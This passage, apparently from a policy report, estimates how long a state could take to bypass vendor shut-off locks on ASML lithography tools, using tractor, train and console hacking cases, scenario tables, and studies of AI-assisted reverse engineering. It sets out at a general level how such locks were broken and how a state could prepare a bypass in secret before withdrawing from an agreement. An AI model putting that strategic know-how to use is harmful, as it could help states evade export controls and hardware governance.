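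Russia may already be running ASML tools with less help. *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga* (Klever and Veldkamp, 2024) gives the Dutch ministers' October 2024 reply to questions about a press report that Russians were making chips for weapons with old ASML machines. If the report is right, old tools can stay useful for more than two years in a country under sanctions. This is weak evidence about EUV tools, because old machines print much coarser patterns and can drift further out of adjustment before the chips fail. There are also probably more used parts for old machines on the market.

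The nearest evidence for EUV is a machine that China is trying to build itself. According to The Economist, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year and was testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028, but most industry experts thought this unrealistic and said a fully functional machine could be a decade away.

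Building an EUV tool is much harder than reviving one that was working a week ago, with its mirrors in place and its parts already adjusted to each other, so the Shenzhen project is little help in estimating how long a revival would take. It is more useful as a warning not to count a revival as a success until the tool makes chips. The Shenzhen team included people who knew ASML's technology from the inside, and it had no vendor lock to defeat, but it had still made no chips months after the prototype was complete enough to test.

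## How long a state would need: an estimate from the cases

There is no public record of anyone running a lithography tool after its vendor shut it off, so an estimate has to start from other machines. The table lists the attempts and workarounds described so far. "Unknown" means no public account gives the answer.

| Case | Who tried | Team size | Access | Time to first break | Repeatable? | Production restored? |
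|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deere dealer software, by 2017 | Crackers in Eastern Europe | Unknown | Dealer software | Unknown | Yes, by copying | Apparently, on some tractors |
| Deere displays, 2022 | Sick Codes | 1, with some help | Displays on a bench | Months | Yes, about an hour each | Not shown |
| Harvesters from Melitopol, 2022 | Consultants in Russia | Unknown | Whole machines | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
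| Newag trains, 2022 | Researchers hired by a workshop | 3 | Trains and two spare computers | 7 to 8 weeks | Yes, about a dozen trains | Yes |
| Relocation locks on machine tools | No documented attempt | Unknown | Whole machines | Unknown | Unknown | Weapons plants ran machines without a known break |
| DMG MORI factory in Ulyanovsk, 2024 | Russian state | At least 40 workers | The plant and most former staff | No lock reported | Not applicable | First machine after about 7 months |
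| Xbox, 2001 | Andrew Huang | 1 | Console | Under 3 months | Yes | Not applicable |
| Nintendo Switch, 2017 | Hobbyists | Unknown | Consoles | Under 2 years | Apparently | Not applicable |
| Xbox One, 2013 model | Markus Gaasedelen | 1 | Consoles and home-made instruments | About 2 years | Yes, on that model | Not applicable |
| PlayStation 2 security chip | A hobbyist | 1 | Console | 4 years | Unknown | Not applicable |
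| Nintendo Switch 2 | Hackers using AI | Unknown | Consoles | About 16 months after launch | Unknown | Not applicable |
| ASML lithography tools | No documented attempt | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### What the cases share and where they differ

Of the locked machines in the table, only the Polish trains have a known team, a known time and a documented return to work. The lock on the Deere display was broken, but this did not return a machine to work, and iFixit's *Playing Doom on a John Deere (And Why It Matters)* described it as a long way from driving a combine with new software into a field.

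In each documented break, the attackers had the hardware or software in their possession. They found a stored value they could change, a leaked secret, or a weakness in how a chip starts up. Nobody is known to have defeated sound encryption by calculation. For both displays and consoles, repeating a break was much quicker than finding it.

The times to a first break range from under two months to four years, a difference that has more to do with the lock than with team size. Newag's trains accepted altered values from an outsider, whereas Microsoft designed the Xbox One expecting its owner to attack it.

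The machines also needed different amounts of work after unlocking, and the consoles and freshly overhauled trains needed almost none. In Ulyanovsk, the first machine took about seven months even with no known lock to defeat. Building machine tools differs from running lithography tools, but the case is a good reason to estimate the time to resume production separately from the time to defeat a lock.

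### Four stages and three scenarios

A state's work divides into four stages. In the first, access and study, a team copies the software from the tool's controllers and finds out what stops the tool. The team then breaks the lock for the first time, extends the method to every tool, and finally restores production.

The stages can overlap, especially if the lock is strong. According to TechSpot, the Xbox One break let researchers read previously encrypted firmware. A team facing a similar lock would have to do some of its studying after the first break.

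The scenarios below are illustrative, with figures in weeks. They assume that a state has 40 identical tools, ten spare sets of controllers and the engineers who ran the tools before. They also assume that it gets no help from the vendor, starts work on the day of the shut-off and finishes each stage before starting the next.

| Stage | Reversible stop | Expiring permission | Erased calibration |
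|---|---|---|---|
| Access and study | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| First break | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Spread to all 40 tools | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Restored production | 6 | 8 | 52 |
| **Total** | **24** | **76** | **70** |

Access and study takes longest for the reversible stop. The Polish researchers needed seven or eight weeks for study and first break together. A lithography tool has far more software, so the scenario allows 14 weeks for the same two steps. Once the team knows what to change, it can treat ten tools a week. The last six weeks are for restarting tools that have stood idle for months and checking the wafers they produce. If the study took twice as long, the total would rise from 24 weeks to 34.

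With an expiring permission, the first break takes more than half of the total time, because a hardware root of trust keeps the controllers from running an altered program. Gaasedelen spent about two years on a problem of this kind. The estimate of 40 weeks for several well-equipped teams working in parallel is a guess. If the controllers had no hardware root of trust, eight weeks might be enough for the first break, and the total would fall to 44 weeks. If extra people and money did not help, the first break would take 104 weeks and the total would be 140.

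The method spreads more slowly in this scenario because technicians may have to modify every controller by hand. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes several hardware changes to each console and suggests that few readers could repeat them at home. A state's technicians could make such changes, but they would work slowly on controllers they couldn't replace.

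Restoring production takes the most time when the vendor has erased the calibration data. Suppose the team needs 26 weeks to measure the first tool and write software that calculates its corrections. Six crews then spend four weeks on each of the other 39 tools, which takes another 26 weeks. Half of those tools would be printing again about three months before the last one, so a state that needed only some of its capacity would not have to wait the full 70 weeks.

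The 52-week estimate is the least certain in the table because none of the cases involved recalibrating a machine of comparable precision without its maker. Even so, the scenarios indicate that a weak lock that erases data could delay production nearly as long as a strong lock that leaves the data intact.

### Preparing before withdrawal

A state that plans to leave an agreement can start work before the shut-off, because it already has the tools. If it completes the study and the first break in secret, the work left after withdrawal falls from 24 weeks to 10 for the reversible stop, and from 76 to 20 for the expiring permission. For erased calibration, it falls only from 70 weeks to 56, unless the state has also made a backup. If a good backup cut the time to restore production to ten weeks, 14 weeks of work would remain after withdrawal.

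Preparation therefore helps most against the expiring permission, which looked like the strongest lock when the state started from nothing. A vendor that tells a government "this lock will hold for 18 months" is assuming that nobody starts work on a bypass in advance.

The Polish researchers compared locked trains with working ones, but a team preparing in secret before a shut-off would have only working tools to study. It would have to let the permission on a spare controller lapse, or work out from the program what a stop command would do. It could not confirm that its method worked on a complete tool without risking a stop that the vendor would notice. Ordering ten spare sets of controllers from the vendor might also attract attention.

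A software update from the vendor might close the flaw the team was relying on, even if the vendor didn't know about the team's work, and part of that work would have to start again. Only a flaw in the permanent startup program is safe from such updates.

A lock also adds no delay while the state is waiting for something else. Suppose unlocking the tools takes nine months after withdrawal and the state's other preparations take six. If both start on the same day, the lock delays the state by three months. In general, the delay is the unlocking time minus the time for other preparations, or zero if the other preparations take longer. If the state had done five of the nine months' work in advance, it would finish the remaining four months' work before its other preparations, and the lock would cause no delay.

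That subtraction can include only work that doesn't need the locked tools. A state can hire engineers, stockpile materials and build data centres while its tools are off. Test runs of a new chip need those tools, so any time for test runs comes after the unlocking.

Withholding service is a separate source of delay. Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to order companies to stop servicing sensitive chipmaking equipment that Chinese firms had bought before the Dutch controls began. Such an order does not stop any tool immediately, but it affects even tools that have no lock or whose lock the state has already bypassed. A state that bypassed the lock in three months could still lose output in the following year as parts wore out.

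### How far the estimate could be off

Only two of the break times in the table come from industrial machines, and one of those is recorded only as "months". Most of the rest come from consoles. A probability can't be calculated from this sample.

Unpublished failures could make the estimate much too short. Suppose ten teams attack similar locks. Four succeed after two, three, six and nine months and give talks about it, while six give up after a year and say nothing. Someone who knew only about the talks would put the typical time at four or five months, although most of the teams had failed to break the lock in twelve. Secret successes can have the opposite effect, since an intelligence agency that had broken the lock on an industrial controller would be unlikely to announce it.

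With more money and people, a state should be able to do the work faster than a hobbyist, though not every step would be shorter. A secret programme may also take longer to start than a workshop that can simply hire three researchers.

Test hardware is a bigger difference, because a state can't replace a ruined lithography tool the way a hobbyist can replace a console. A team would experiment on the tool's controllers, which contain the lock and fit on a bench. But it would eventually have to connect an altered controller to the real machine, where a wrong command could damage a mirror that only Zeiss can make. Careful engineers would test for longer before taking that risk, and the bypass times from trains and consoles don't include that extra testing.

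An estimate of weeks is most plausible for a factory that had a joint service contract and whose tools were stopped by an unprotected command sent through ordinary maintenance access. The factory's engineers would already have documentation and training, so if they had also copied the software beforehand, they might restart a tool faster than the Polish researchers restarted their train. Production could follow within weeks if the calibration was intact and the tools had been idle only briefly.

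The strongest argument that a state would need years combines a permission that expires, calibration data that only the vendor can restore, and a root of trust as good as the one in the later Xbox One models, which nobody has publicly broken. The state would also have to keep the tools running without ASML's parts or engineers. If any one of these problems took two years to solve, the state would need at least two years, however quickly it solved the others.

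An estimate of weeks seems more plausible for starting a tool than for restoring production across a whole factory. An estimate of years assumes protections that ASML is not known to use on its existing tools. For those tools, a working bypass within several months seems more likely than one within weeks or one that takes years, provided that the vendor has not erased anything. It is much harder to judge how long the tools would then take to make good wafers.

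### Published estimates for locks against states

No one appears to have published an estimate, in months, of how long a state would need to bypass a hardware lock on an industrial machine. The closest work concerns proposed locks on AI chips, and it mostly ranks attackers by their resources.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes companies avoiding rules, well-funded groups outside government, and states with laboratories for taking chips apart. He expects companies to look mainly for weak software, and well-funded groups to manage selective physical attacks. He thinks states can realistically edit a chip's circuits or read signals inside it, but that doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible.

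That argument applies less well to lithography tools than to AI chips. If each of the 40 tools had 20 locked controllers, the state would have 800 chips to deal with, and fewer if it only needed enough tools for a limited programme. Each tool is also worth far more than an AI chip, so the state could justify spending weeks of laboratory work on each one. Ansari's point about scale works in a vendor's favour only if every controller needs slow, individual treatment and the state needs many controllers.

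Petrie designed his AI chip lock mainly to stop a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as the more ambitious threat, and notes that such a state may have helped make the chips or know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography.

In one variant of his design, each checking circuit stores 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence must supply 50 of them, chosen at random. An attacker who saved every licence over five years, about 100 in all, would know up to half of the secret bits. To forge a new licence, the attacker would still have to guess about 25 bits, which allows 2^25, or roughly 34 million, combinations. At one attempt per second, trying them all would take a little over a year.

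This is a limit on guessing, not a forecast of how long a state would need. A state with a chip laboratory could try to read the stored bits directly, though it would have to repeat the work for each circuit that has its own secret.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chips that destroy their own function when tampered with as moderately feasible and one to five years away. That estimate covers only the time needed to develop the protection, not how long it would withstand an attacker who has the chip.

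*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains why ordinary product security is a poor guide. Under an agreement between governments, the users of the hardware may themselves be the attackers, and successful cheating could bring large economic or military advantages, so the protection has to be unusually reliable. An industrial controller built to keep outsiders out of a factory network was not designed to resist attacks by such an owner.

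### Does AI shorten the work?

AI systems now speed up one part of the job, understanding an unfamiliar program without its source code. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine AI models two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. Three models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, understood both programs about as well as the ten best human analysts. These models took about 11 minutes per program, roughly seven times faster than the best analysts on one program (75 minutes) and four times faster on the other (47 minutes).

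Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. So a vendor's government could not reliably deny this help to a state by closing that state's accounts with American AI companies.

The two programs were compact, and the models only had to read them. Doria and colleagues also measured 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the type of program, were too large to fit in even a large working memory. A model would have to examine a lithography tool's millions of lines of code piece by piece. Weaker models sometimes examined little of the program but still wrote a confident account of it, and a team could lose days if nobody checked.

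AI may also let a state use less experienced people. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 novices and 24 experts working with and without AI help. With AI, the novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98%, to roughly the experts' level, while the experts gained little and were sometimes misled. The study was run in 2024 and 2025, so it probably understates how much current systems would help an expert.

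The UK's AI Security Institute measures the length of security tasks, including reverse engineering, that AI can complete alone. By February 2026 that length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and two later models beat the trend. But the longest task in the set would take a human expert 12 hours. The Polish train job took up to 24 person-weeks, or 960 hours at 40 hours a week, which is 80 times as long.

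Physical work remains a bottleneck. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in the firmware of small embedded devices. The agents asked the researchers to buy test equipment and operate the devices by hand. After observing the real device, an agent found that one reported flaw was false. The researchers conclude that checking firmware on physical hardware is slow and that the hardware is often scarce.

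Suppose six of the ten weeks of study in the reversible stop scenario are spent reading code, and AI makes that reading five times faster. That would save about five weeks, cutting the total from 24 weeks to about 19. The same saving would cut the erased calibration scenario only from 70 weeks to about 65. To make much difference there, AI would have to help with measuring and adjusting the tools.

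For an expiring permission, AI could matter more if it found a flaw in the root of trust. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that found previously unknown security flaws in root-of-trust projects already in production. The agents used each project's security requirements and test setup, which a vendor has but an outside attacker usually doesn't. If the design is open source, as some proposals for AI chips recommend, the vendor and the attacker can both run the same search.

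The vendor has the advantage of being able to search for flaws before it ships the chip. After that, the attacker's position improves with time. The startup program in a controller made in 2026 will be the same in 2036, but a state could attack it with the AI systems of 2036. A vendor of machines that run for decades therefore can't judge its lock only by the tools available when it builds the machine.

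### What designers could change

A vendor that wanted a stronger lock could start by fixing the weaknesses found in these cases. It could use a hardware root of trust to protect both the program and the stored lock status, and add sensors like those in the later Xbox One models. A state that could have bypassed the lock in weeks might then need months or years. Honest repairs would also become harder, because an independent engineer could no longer restore a damaged controller without the vendor.

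With short-lived permissions, a state can't get around the lock just by unplugging the network, but the customer depends on the vendor every day. In Petrie's design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a factory recovering from a power cut would need new permissions before it could restart. He suggests delivering them by satellite link or by hand in an emergency. He also warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would be permanently disabled. For a factory full of tools that cost €200 million each, the vendor would need to back up those keys in several places, and each backup would increase the risk of theft.

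Setting the length of the permission means balancing these risks. With a three-day permission, a four-day network failure stops an honest customer's production. A 30-day permission would outlast almost any failure, and would give a state at most 27 more days of production than the three-day one after the vendor cut it off. If the purpose is to delay a breakout by many months, the longer permission shortens that delay only slightly and is much easier to sell.

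Placing checks in many of a tool's controllers would force an attacker to defeat or replace each one. Petrie's chip design uses the same idea, but Ansari doubts that its checking circuits could stay as small as planned once designers added protection against glitches and against leaks through power use. More checks also add parts that can fail. If a lock mistakenly stopped each of a customer's 40 tools for one day a year, the customer would lose 40 tool-days of production a year, even without a dispute.

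The vendor could control a tool less conspicuously by encrypting its calibration data and including the key in each permission. When a permission expired, the data would become unreadable but would not be erased, so the vendor could easily reverse a mistake. Encryption would also make a backup less useful to the state, although the tool has to decrypt the data to use it, and a determined team might copy it then.

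If designers can't guarantee that a lock will hold against a state, they can at least make an attack visible. Ansari compares this to the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which aim to detect cheating but can't physically prevent it. Seals and chip records that show tampering would be particularly useful for detecting preparation before withdrawal. A state could still study a spare controller in secret, but inspectors who counted and examined the spares could notice. Other governments would then learn of the plan while the vendor was still servicing the tools, and that warning might be more useful than a lock that held a few months longer.

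Customers have to accept all this, and many would not want a foreign company or government to decide each day whether their factories can run. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist such control as a threat to their sovereignty. He mentions a proposal to require approval from a majority of a group of governments, which would protect a customer from one hostile government but could slow a justified shut-off. Regular outside audits could reassure buyers that the lock does only what the vendor claims.

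New locks would also take years to develop and install. For AI chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or five and a half to eight years in total. A vendor might fit new controllers to a few hundred lithography tools sooner, if their owners let its engineers in. UBS analysts expect China to mass-produce its own immersion DUV tools, the more advanced kind of DUV, within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. They expect no viable Chinese alternative to EUV within a decade. A new lock on DUV tools could therefore arrive after China had stopped depending on imported ones, while a lock on EUV tools would probably still be useful for years.
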